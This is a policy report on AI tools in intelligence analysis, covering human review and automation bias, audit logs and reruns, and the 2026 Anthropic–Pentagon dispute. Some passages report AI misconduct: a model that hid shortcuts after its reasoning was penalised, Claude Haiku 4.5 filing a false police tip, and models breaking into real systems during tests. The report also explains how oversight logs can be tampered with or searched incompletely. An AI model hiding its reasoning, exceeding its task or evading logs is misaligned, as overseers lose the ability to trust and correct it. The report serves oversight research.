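People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may act on wrong output, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

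### What the reviewer can see

"Human review" can mean several arrangements, and some give the reviewer a much better chance than others.

| Arrangement | What the person can still see | Time left to look |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst drafts, model edits | Her own draft, the edited text and the reports she has read | Enough to compare a paragraph, unless the deadline is very close |
| Model drafts, analyst approves | The draft and the reports it cites; other reports only if she searches for them | Whatever remains of the time the tool was meant to save |
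| Model checks an analyst's draft | Her own text with the model's comments | The most, since nothing changes until she accepts a comment |
| Officer supervises several AI agents | Finished products and any record of the steps behind them | A fraction of the day for each agent |

The port analyst could have caught both harmful edits with a minute's comparison, because she had read all three reports and had written "unlikely" herself. Her manager saw only the edited version and had nothing to compare it with.

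If a model writes the first draft, the analyst may have no judgement of her own to compare it with. Reading 400 reports at three minutes each would take her 20 hours. If she has only an afternoon, she will probably read the few that the draft cites and never see the ones it leaves out.

When a model only comments on her draft, the danger is that it finds nothing wrong and she skips her own second reading.

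Supervising agents is the hardest case, and the CIA expects its officers to manage teams of them within a decade. An officer who receives 24 products in an eight-hour day has at most 20 minutes for each. Mistakes may also be harder to trace because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns, an AI agent's mistaken judgement can become embedded in later steps. If one agent left the date out of a summary, a second might treat the report as current and a third might then write "very unlikely", and the officer would see a conclusion that matched the summary.

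### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right.

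People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they learn its limits. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

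In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original experiment. On the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9 per cent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

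The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Military training may explain it, but the experiment can't establish that because attendance at West Point wasn't randomly assigned. Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice, which both groups failed to follow in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

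These results are encouraging for officers who evaluate a clear recommendation, but noticing a missing caveat is a different task. Participants always knew what the adviser had recommended, so the experiment could not measure how often people overlook a problem that nobody has raised. Although analysts have more than ten seconds, they must find the change before they can decide whether to accept it.

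### Doctors who check a model's text

Doctors are a closer comparison in some ways, since they check a model's prose while busy and are responsible for the result. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors dealt with 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors.

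According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75 per cent of them considered the drafts safe. The study was small, and doctors might take more care with real patients, but they might also have less time.

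Other research has used errors that a model made by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors on questions about skin disease. The doctors answered each question alone, saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

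When the doctors had answered correctly before seeing a wrong answer from the model, they were much more likely to give up their own answer if they thought a cited source supported the model's. They did so in 15 of 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported it, and in only two of 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, this is a serious warning for intelligence agencies, which rely on retrieval and citations to make a model's answers checkable. Reviewers may be more likely to accept a wrong sentence when a real report seems to support it than when no report is cited.

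In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to judge whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when a reversal occurred.

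The best evidence in favour of review comes from medical notes. According to *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Clinicians probably did well because they could remember the conversation. The port analyst was in much the same position, because she knew what she had written. But *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to notice, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

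Careful checking takes time. In one simulation that *For the record* describes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that correcting mistakes in AI drafts can take up doctors' time. If an agency counts the minutes a tool saves on drafting, it should subtract the minutes its analysts spend checking.

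### Writing assistants that change the writer's mind

An analyst can't easily correct a model's slant if she has begun to share it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences.

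People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any suggestions, and the effect persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on the post, so participants hadn't simply accepted suggestions to finish quickly.

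Their opinions changed too. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few people recognised that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, even among those who disagreed with it (30 per cent).

A larger study published in March 2026 covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that its two experiments involved more than 2,500 people. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggested text were affected. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that his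 team had warned people before and after the task that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped".

Intelligence analysts may resist this better than the public, because they know their subjects and have to cite evidence. The researchers also deliberately made their assistants strongly biased, whereas an agency would presumably try to avoid bias. But the results weaken the assumption that an analyst can accept a model's useful suggestions without the model affecting her judgement. The results apply most to tools that suggest text as she writes. If a tool edits a paragraph she has already finished, she at least has a version that the model didn't influence.

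### How many changes get through

A small error rate adds up quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model edits 500 paragraphs a day at one agency and changes the meaning of 2 per cent of them, or ten paragraphs. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, they correct six and miss four. Over 250 working days, readers would receive about 1,000 altered paragraphs.

A catch rate of 60 per cent is better than the doctors managed in the patient-message simulation. But at two minutes per paragraph, checking all 500 would take nearly 17 hours a day, and 490 of the paragraphs would have nothing wrong with them.

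How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same changes. In each case below, a single reviewer catches six of the ten changes on average.

| How visible the changes are | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a separate 60 per cent chance of catching any change | 4 | 1.6 |
| Five are easy (90 per cent chance) and five are hard (30 per cent) | 4 | 2.5 |
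| Six are obvious and four are invisible to both | 4 | 4 |

The last row describes two managers who read only the finished text. Neither can tell that "very unlikely" used to be "unlikely", so a third manager doing the same wouldn't help. It would be better to have one person compare the edited text with the draft, which would reveal the changed probability, and another compare it with the source reports, which might reveal that the analyst's original judgement was wrong.

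Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the changes when the model is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate model may still be the right choice. If it altered only 0.5 per cent of the 500 paragraphs, readers would receive at most 2.5 altered paragraphs a day, even if reviewers caught none. But the agency shouldn't then claim that human review made the system safe.

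### Ways to improve the review

Tracked changes are the simplest remedy. If the editing tool had marked every difference from the analyst's draft, she wouldn't have had to search for "very" or remember the missing caveat. None of the experiments above tested tracked changes for intelligence papers, but related research supports this. Marked edits are very easy to check, and according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on AI but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

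A page with 80 marked changes is less useful, because a reviewer may accept them all at once. The tool could separate changes to probability words, caveats and source descriptions from changes to punctuation, and require her to accept each important change individually. If a model wrote the whole draft, there would be no earlier version to compare it with, so the tool could instead show the passage from the source report beside each sentence. She would have to read the passage to decide whether it supports the sentence, since Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that its presence alone may mislead her.

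Another remedy is to have the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The doctors who abandoned correct answers had all answered first. The participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also answered first when they judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed 32.7 per cent of their answers when a biased AI disagreed with them, but only 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Recording a judgement in advance is still useful because a manager can ask the analyst why she changed it. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

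Writing first takes time and doesn't always give better results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. Reserving the rule for key judgements would make sense.

Agencies could also assign someone to argue that an edited paragraph misrepresents its sources. This gives the reviewer a reason to look for faults, though it can become a formality if she has to object to every paper. A model can easily produce objections, but a person still has to check them.

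The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets, who all learn about working with AI at West Point, did better than civilians. But Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most often, so a short introductory course might increase confidence more than skill. General warnings also failed in the writing experiments. Specific information looks more promising. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. An agency could tell its analysts that a tool often removes caveats about the age of a source.

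Regular work without the model would help analysts keep the skills they need to check it. This matters more when an agency has lost experienced people. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* notes that buyouts and early retirements have reduced the number of experienced US analysts, which also makes AI more attractive. If new analysts learn the job mainly by approving a model's drafts, they may never develop the judgement they need to review them. An agency might have each analyst write one paper a month unaided. This would slow the work somewhat, but it would give the agency human work to compare with the model's.

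An agency could measure its reviewers by adding a few deliberate errors to the drafts they check, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors. Before a paper left the building, the agency would have to remove any of these errors that the reviewers had missed. Records of ordinary use can also help. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, from a hospital system's logs, that 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the AI drafts available to them. A low figure suggests that people are exercising some choice, but it doesn't show whether they rejected the right drafts.

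### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) proposes five principles for officials who use models in policymaking: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the accountability principle, a named person must answer for work a model contributed to and can't pass that responsibility to the model.

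They add that accountability is possible only where control and rigour already exist. Control means that people decide what the model does and can still do the work without it. Rigour means that they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against the original sources. Putting an analyst's name on a paper is the easiest part of this advice to follow, but she also needs time to check the sources.

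It is fair to hold the port analyst responsible for the edit, because she could have compared two short paragraphs and rejected it. It is also fair to hold her manager responsible for approving a paper that didn't cover what would happen if the port closed, because that gap was visible in the finished text. But it isn't fair to blame the manager for missing the word "very" unless she had the earlier draft.

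Suppose the agency disciplines the manager anyway. She can only say, truthfully, that the paragraph looked fine, and later reviewers will miss the same kind of change. The agency would learn nothing about the tool or the workload. To find out why the error got through, it would have to question whoever decided that managers should see only finished text. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if the armed forces' official procedures have staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from decisions higher up, not from the operator's automation bias.

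One objection is that this gives careless reviewers an excuse, since anyone can claim after a mistake that they were too busy. Agencies could reduce this problem by recording what each signature means. A reviewer might certify that she had compared the edit with the draft, read the cited reports, or only read the final text. If she certified a comparison she never made, she would clearly be at fault. If she reported that she had no time to make one, her superior would have to give her more time, accept the risk in writing, or hold the paper back.

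In the CRAFT paper, for example, Fourie and colleagues disclose that they used a language model to help collect and synthesise material, draft a summary table and edit the final text. They say they verified the facts and take responsibility for the content. They also recommend fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. That is sensible in general, but the port analyst asked for help with language and the model changed the substance.

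### What would settle the question

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and finds that collection and analysis have received far more attention than verification and reporting. It still recommends that analysts keep responsibility for verification. That may well be the best available arrangement, but it leaves open how often analysts would succeed.

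An agency could find out by testing cleared analysts and managers on realistic papers with their usual deadlines. The researchers would include both a model's own errors and planted ones, because planted errors may be easier to spot. They would randomly assign reviewers to see the final text alone, the text with tracked changes, or the text after writing their own judgement. They would count the errors each group caught, the correct sentences it wrongly changed and the minutes it spent. Two people would separately review some of the same paragraphs, to show how often both missed the same error.

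The researchers would need about 82 altered paragraphs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent. If 2 per cent of paragraphs were altered, each group would need about 4,100 paragraphs in total, and somewhat more to allow for differences between reviewers. Altering a larger share would reduce the number of paragraphs needed, but reviewers who found errors more often would probably become more alert than they are at work.

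If reviewers using tracked changes caught nearly all the edits in the time they normally have, there would be a good case for holding the analyst accountable for edits to her text. If they still missed a third, the official who approved the tool would have to answer for an error rate that the agency already knew its reviewers couldn't fix.

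## Can audit logs show how a judgement was reached?

An audit log is a protected record of who did what on a system and when, and it may contain traces of an error that all the reviewers missed. Classified networks have had these logs for years, mainly to catch spies, intruders and careless staff. A log can be excellent evidence of who opened a secret report without helping to explain why an assessment calls a port closure "very unlikely".

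### What logs on classified networks record

The intelligence community's public rules on auditing are in ODNI's *Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (Intelligence Community Standard 500-27, 2011), which ODNI released in 2016 after a freedom of information request. The standard directs agencies to audit their systems to protect intelligence, identify insider threats, detect intruders, reveal misuse and follow trends in use.

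Agencies must record events such as logging on, opening or changing a file, printing, copying to a disc and altering someone's permissions. Each entry needs the time, the type of event, the system, the user or program responsible, the files involved and whether the action succeeded. After a leak, a security officer can use these entries to list everyone who opened a report in the previous month and see which of them printed it.

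In the port case, the same entries would show that the analyst opened three reports, started an editing tool and changed a file, but not that the change was from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". The list of events includes none specific to AI models, probably because the document is old enough to use Netscape and Lotus Notes as its examples of software.

The standard also requires systems to be able, when there is a lawful reason, to capture keystrokes, screens and the full content of applications, and to keep identical copies of files in another place. Keystrokes alone would miss the port edit, because the analyst never typed "very", but copies of the file from before and after the edit would reveal it. Since 2011, agencies should therefore have had the technical means to settle a case like this, but it isn't public whether any of them use it on editing tools.

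ODNI also requires agencies to protect the logs from tampering, limit access to staff who need them and monitor those staff. Agencies can share the logs in a common format, which ODNI's *Enterprise Audit* describes. It is unclear whether ODNI has updated the 2011 rules. The Federation of American Scientists leaves them off its list of public directives, so a newer version might not appear there either.

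The rest of the federal government works from a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its "audit and accountability" family covers what to log, how to protect the logs and how long to keep them. Organisations choose controls according to the harm a failure could cause. Wisconsin's *Audit and Accountability Standard* (2024), which is based on the catalogue, adopts all the controls for low-impact systems and some of those for moderate-impact ones. One control in the family calls for evidence that prevents people from falsely denying what they did, which would be useful if a manager claimed that she had never approved a paper. But "accountability" in this family mostly means tracing an action to a user, and doesn't require the user to justify the action to anyone.

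Neither set of rules fixes a retention period for every log, and ODNI refers agencies to their own records schedules. A short period might be enough for a 30-day forecast about a port, but Congress was still responding to the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons two years after it appeared. If the agencies had deleted their logs after a year, investigators would have had only the finished text and people's memories.

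### A full record of the port edit

When an analyst uses a model, the log needs to include her input, the model's output, and everything else that could have affected that output. She may never see the standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that agencies and suppliers usually add to every request. A supplier can also replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name or appearance.

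Here is an invented record for the port paragraph:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| User and task | Analyst 4471; 30-day port assessment; 14 May, 15:42 | Who used the tool, and for which paper |
| Instruction | "Tighten this paragraph" | She didn't ask for a stronger judgement |
| Text supplied | Her 63-word paragraph, in full | Her draft said "unlikely" |
| Standing instructions | Version 12: "Write confidently. Cut needless qualifications." Approved by the head of the editing-tool team, 2 March | A possible cause, and who approved it |
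| Model and settings | Exact version; medium randomness | What to run again |
| Documents retrieved | None | The model had no new evidence |
| Documents withheld | None; the tool made no search | Access limits played no part |
| Output | The 46-word paragraph, in full | The model added "very" and removed the caveat |
| Analyst's edits | None; accepted whole after 40 seconds | The model's wording became hers |
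| Approval | Manager opened the final text only; approved 16:24 | The manager had nothing to compare it with |
| Release | 17:05, to 212 readers | Who needs a correction |

From this record, an agency's director can learn most of what they would want to know. It also changes who has to explain the judgement. Someone with only the finished paper would suspect the analyst, but someone with the record can ask the head of the editing-tool team why a tool for intelligence analysts had instructions to "write confidently".

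The record doesn't show whether she read the 46 words and agreed with them or skimmed them and missed "very", since forty seconds is enough time for either. It also can't show whether "unlikely" was a good judgement in the first place. An investigator would need the three reports to assess that.

The log's usefulness depends on which drafts it contains. If the agency kept the 46-word version and discarded the 63-word one, most of the right-hand column would be lost. ODNI's citation rules wouldn't prevent this, because they don't cover earlier drafts.

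Even a complete log can miss some of a model's influence. In the experiments on writing assistants, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's even when they accepted none of its text. A log of such a session would contain rejected suggestions followed by sentences the analyst typed herself, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had not influenced her.

### "Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models"

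Three computer scientists at Brown University, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, present the most detailed public design for such a log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). They argue that organisations keep the necessary facts in too many places. Engineers record technical changes in one set of tools, while the approval for a change may be in an email and the reason for it may have been given in a meeting nobody minuted. Their proposed audit trail puts the technical changes, approvals and reasons in one dated sequence.

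The design has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs attached to existing software send a record whenever something important happens, such as a training run, a new version of a prompt or a request from a user. People add their own records when they approve a model, waive a safeguard or certify that they have done a check. These include a name, a reason and any conditions.
- **Store.** The system adds each record to the end of the log and never overwrites earlier ones.
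- **Use.** An auditor can check that the log is intact, pull out every record for one model or period, compare two versions and export the evidence.

An organisation can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval record to exist before the record of a model going into use. An intelligence agency might require a test of how an editing tool handles probability words before anyone switches it on.

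The log is "tamper-evident", meaning people can still alter it but an auditor can tell that they did. It uses a hash, a short code calculated from data with a standard formula. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. The system calculates each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash, so the records form a chain.

Suppose an official wants to remove "Write confidently" from the port record. If he edits the text, it will no longer match its code. He could recalculate the code, but the new code wouldn't match the copy in the next record, so he would have to recalculate every later record as well.

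Someone who controls the entire log could do that with a simple program. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest stronger protections, such as digital signatures or registering codes with an outside timestamping service. An agency could send its latest code to an inspector general every evening. The code wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but if someone later rewrote the log, the new codes wouldn't match the inspector general's copy. The copy would also expose the deletion of the newest records, which the chain alone wouldn't show because it still looks valid with its end cut off.

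A chain can't make a record true. If a manager falsely certifies that she compared two drafts, the log will preserve her statement unchanged.

The researchers built a small, free software library to show that the design is practical. It connects to common tools for training and running models, lets officials enter approvals, and checks the chain. They also described how an audit trail would help in two hypothetical cases, a bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage and a medical assistant whose notes leave out follow-up care. They did not run a trial in a real organisation or test whether auditors reached better conclusions with the log than without it, but they list both as future work.

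For intelligence work, the software would need to keep the full text of requests and answers. To protect privacy, the part that monitors a model in use instead stores a code for each, with an optional short preview. An investigator can use a code to confirm that a saved draft is genuine, but can't recover the words "very unlikely" from the code. The broader design lets the main log point to fuller records under tighter control. An agency would have to build and pay for those records, although storage shouldn't cost much. At 10 kilobytes per edit, 125,000 edits a year would take up 1.25 gigabytes.

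### Running the edit again

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail records the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. In the port record, a stronger judgement follows a suspicious standing instruction, but the model might have added "very" without it.

With a saved record, an investigator can test this by giving the same model the same paragraph several times. A single run isn't enough, because a model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Even at the least random setting, small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change the text.

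Suppose an investigator reruns the tool 100 times and it writes "very unlikely" in 34 of them. If she had run it only once, she would have had a 66 per cent chance of seeing "unlikely" and might have cleared the tool. With ten reruns, the chance of never seeing "very unlikely" would have been below 2 per cent. She then deletes the standing instruction "Write confidently. Cut needless qualifications." and runs the tool another 100 times, and it writes "very unlikely" in three. The instruction therefore appears to be responsible for about 31 of the first 34. That is good evidence that the agency should rewrite it, though she still can't be certain that the instruction caused the edit under investigation.

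This test requires the same model, because a newer model's behaviour is poor evidence about an older one's. But suppliers retire old versions, and agencies change suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026. An agency could require suppliers to leave a sealed copy of each version on the classified network for as long as its papers matter, but suppliers may resist, because a model is their most valuable property. The agency would also have to preserve the software around the model and, for answers that used retrieval, the database as it stood on the day of the answer, since a search in November may find reports that didn't exist in May.

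### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning in the same way as the rest of their text, so nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the answer. If the port log contained the line "the caveat repeats the source description, so I can remove it", an investigator might accept that as the explanation for the edit, but the model could have removed the caveat for a different reason.

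Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought that the penalty had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

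An agency that buys a model can't tell from the reasoning alone whether something similar happened in training, so it should ask the supplier. It should probably still keep the reasoning, because any open admission in it would be useful. If the port log contained "the user's manager expects the port to stay open, so I should sound sure", an investigator would have a good reason to rerun the paragraph without any mention of the manager. Reasoning is most useful as a source of ideas to test, and a lack of anything suspicious in it proves very little.

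### Who reads the logs?

ODNI's standard tells agencies to review audit data at least once a week. Reviewers mainly look for signs of theft or intrusion, such as printing at odd hours or a program that shouldn't be there, so an editing tool that makes judgements sound more certain would look like normal use.

A police case from 2026 shows how long an action can go unnoticed even when it is recorded. Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.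 The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them.

The tip never reached a detective, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this type of incident as minimal. But the website had a record of the tip the whole time. An agency that reviewed its logs weekly would have had 11 chances to notice it in those 81 days, but would probably have missed it each time unless someone was looking for forms submitted by a model.

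People searching logs can miss an incident, even when they know what they are looking for, if they leave out the records that contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, they discovered a set of transcripts they had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that all four took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Preparing logs for an outside group exposed the gap in the company's own search, which is a point in favour of outside oversight.

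Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no other incidents as serious. People spending two minutes on each would have needed more than 300,000 hours. At that scale, it is hard to avoid using a model to read the logs, but a model might overlook the same kinds of mistakes that it makes. An agency could reduce this risk by using another supplier's model and having people check a sample of the transcripts it cleared.

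An intelligence agency's editing logs would be far smaller. The invented agency's model edits 500 paragraphs a day and changes the meaning of 2 per cent of them. In a five-day week, it makes 2,500 edits, 50 of them harmful. The table compares two ways of searching the week's edits, assuming that 30 of the 50 harmful ones change a probability word and that a person needs two minutes to check each paragraph.

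| Method | Paragraphs a person reads | Time | Harmful edits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 2 |
| Program that flags changed probability words | 50, including 20 false alarms | 1 hour 40 minutes | 30 |

The random sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one harmful edit, so it would soon reveal that the tool has a problem. Over several months, it would also give a good estimate of how often the problem occurs. But it has only a 4 per cent chance of including the port paragraph, which the program would flag every time.

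The program would miss the other 20 harmful edits, such as a dropped dissent or an added motive, so the agency should use both methods. It could also run the program before sending the paper out, when mistakes are still easy to correct. Both methods require the original draft but not the analyst's name.

### The log as a target, and as surveillance of analysts

A complete log would be one of the most valuable targets on the network because it would collect the analysts' questions, doubts and discarded drafts in one place. An intruder who copied it would learn what the agency wanted to know and where its evidence was weak.

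An audit log may also be more highly classified than the work it describes. In the earlier retrieval example, the system withheld two reports from the naval planner. To explain the answer he received, the log has to identify both reports, and one of them is Top Secret and in a compartment, so the planner couldn't read the full log of his question. An investigator reviewing many such questions might need approval for dozens of compartments. One solution is to keep the sensitive text in separate stores, each with its own access rules, and put only codes and references in the central log.

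The people who work on these networks have reasons to worry too. Under ODNI's standard, they see a banner and consent to monitoring of everything they do on the system, but an analyst can't really refuse and keep her job. After the firings and clearance revocations that Julia Curlee describes, she might reasonably fear that someone will search the log for colleagues who doubted the official line. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse to surveil workers. They recommend collecting as little personal material as possible and logging every use of the log.

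An analyst who feels watched might also work out her argument on paper and type only the version she is happy to defend. The log would then be a misleading record of how she reached her judgement.

But the same log can protect her. If she is blamed for writing "very unlikely", the log is her best evidence that she wrote "unlikely". If an aide to the Director tells a drafting tool to make a link between a government and a gang sound stronger, the log may be the only evidence that he did. Whether analysts should welcome the log depends mostly on who can open it. If the agency's leaders can search it freely but an inspector general has to ask them for extracts, the log will mainly be useful for watching staff.

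To investigate the port edit, an agency needs a record of what the analyst gave the model, what the model returned, what she submitted and what her manager approved, along with the settings and standing instructions. For most purposes, it doesn't need every keystroke, and it can leave out her private notes and half-written sentences. Routine checks of the tool could use records without names, and the agency could require an investigator who wanted a name to give a written reason to someone outside the analyst's chain of command. The agency would lose some evidence about how she reached her judgement before she opened the tool, but that seems acceptable if it means analysts don't feel they have to work around the record.

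### A test on past assessments

An agency could test its audit logs by asking investigators to work out, from the logs alone, how past assessments were reached. Cleared researchers would first follow 50 papers while analysts wrote them, noting who introduced each key judgement, what the model changed and whether the analyst noticed. The sample should include some papers in which the model changed nothing important, so that investigators who always blamed the model would get those wrong.

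Six months later, investigators who had never seen the papers would receive only the logs. They would identify who or what first worded the main judgement, which reports the model received, and what each person saw before approving the text. They would also try to work out why the model made its changes, using reruns if the model was still available. A second team would answer the same questions without the logs, using the finished papers and interviews with the authors.

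If the team with the logs correctly traced the main judgement in all 50 papers, its true error rate would probably be below 6 per cent. If it did no better than the team that relied on interviews, the agency would have little reason to keep such a sensitive record. The logs would probably be reliable for showing who wrote and approved what, less reliable for showing why the model made a change, and least reliable for showing whether the analyst had noticed it. In that case, an agency could fairly use them to hold people to what they had signed, but it would still have to ask the port analyst whether she meant "very unlikely".

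## Who sets the limits on use: the supplier, the executive, the courts or Congress?

An audit log can show what an officer asked a model to do, but not whether she was allowed to ask. Law and agency policy usually decide that. But when an agency uses a commercial model, it also signs a contract, in which the supplier can forbid uses that the law permits. Agencies can't easily avoid this by building their own models, because private companies make the most capable ones.

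Two such terms led to a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026, and then two lawsuits. Neither concerned written assessments. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the port analyst could have used Claude without breaking it. But a supplier could also forbid agencies to send out assessments that no person had reviewed, and that would lead to the same argument about whether a supplier should set such limits.

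### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account, and the two sides mostly don't dispute the facts it sets out. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human involvement.

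In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Secretary keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.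 Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

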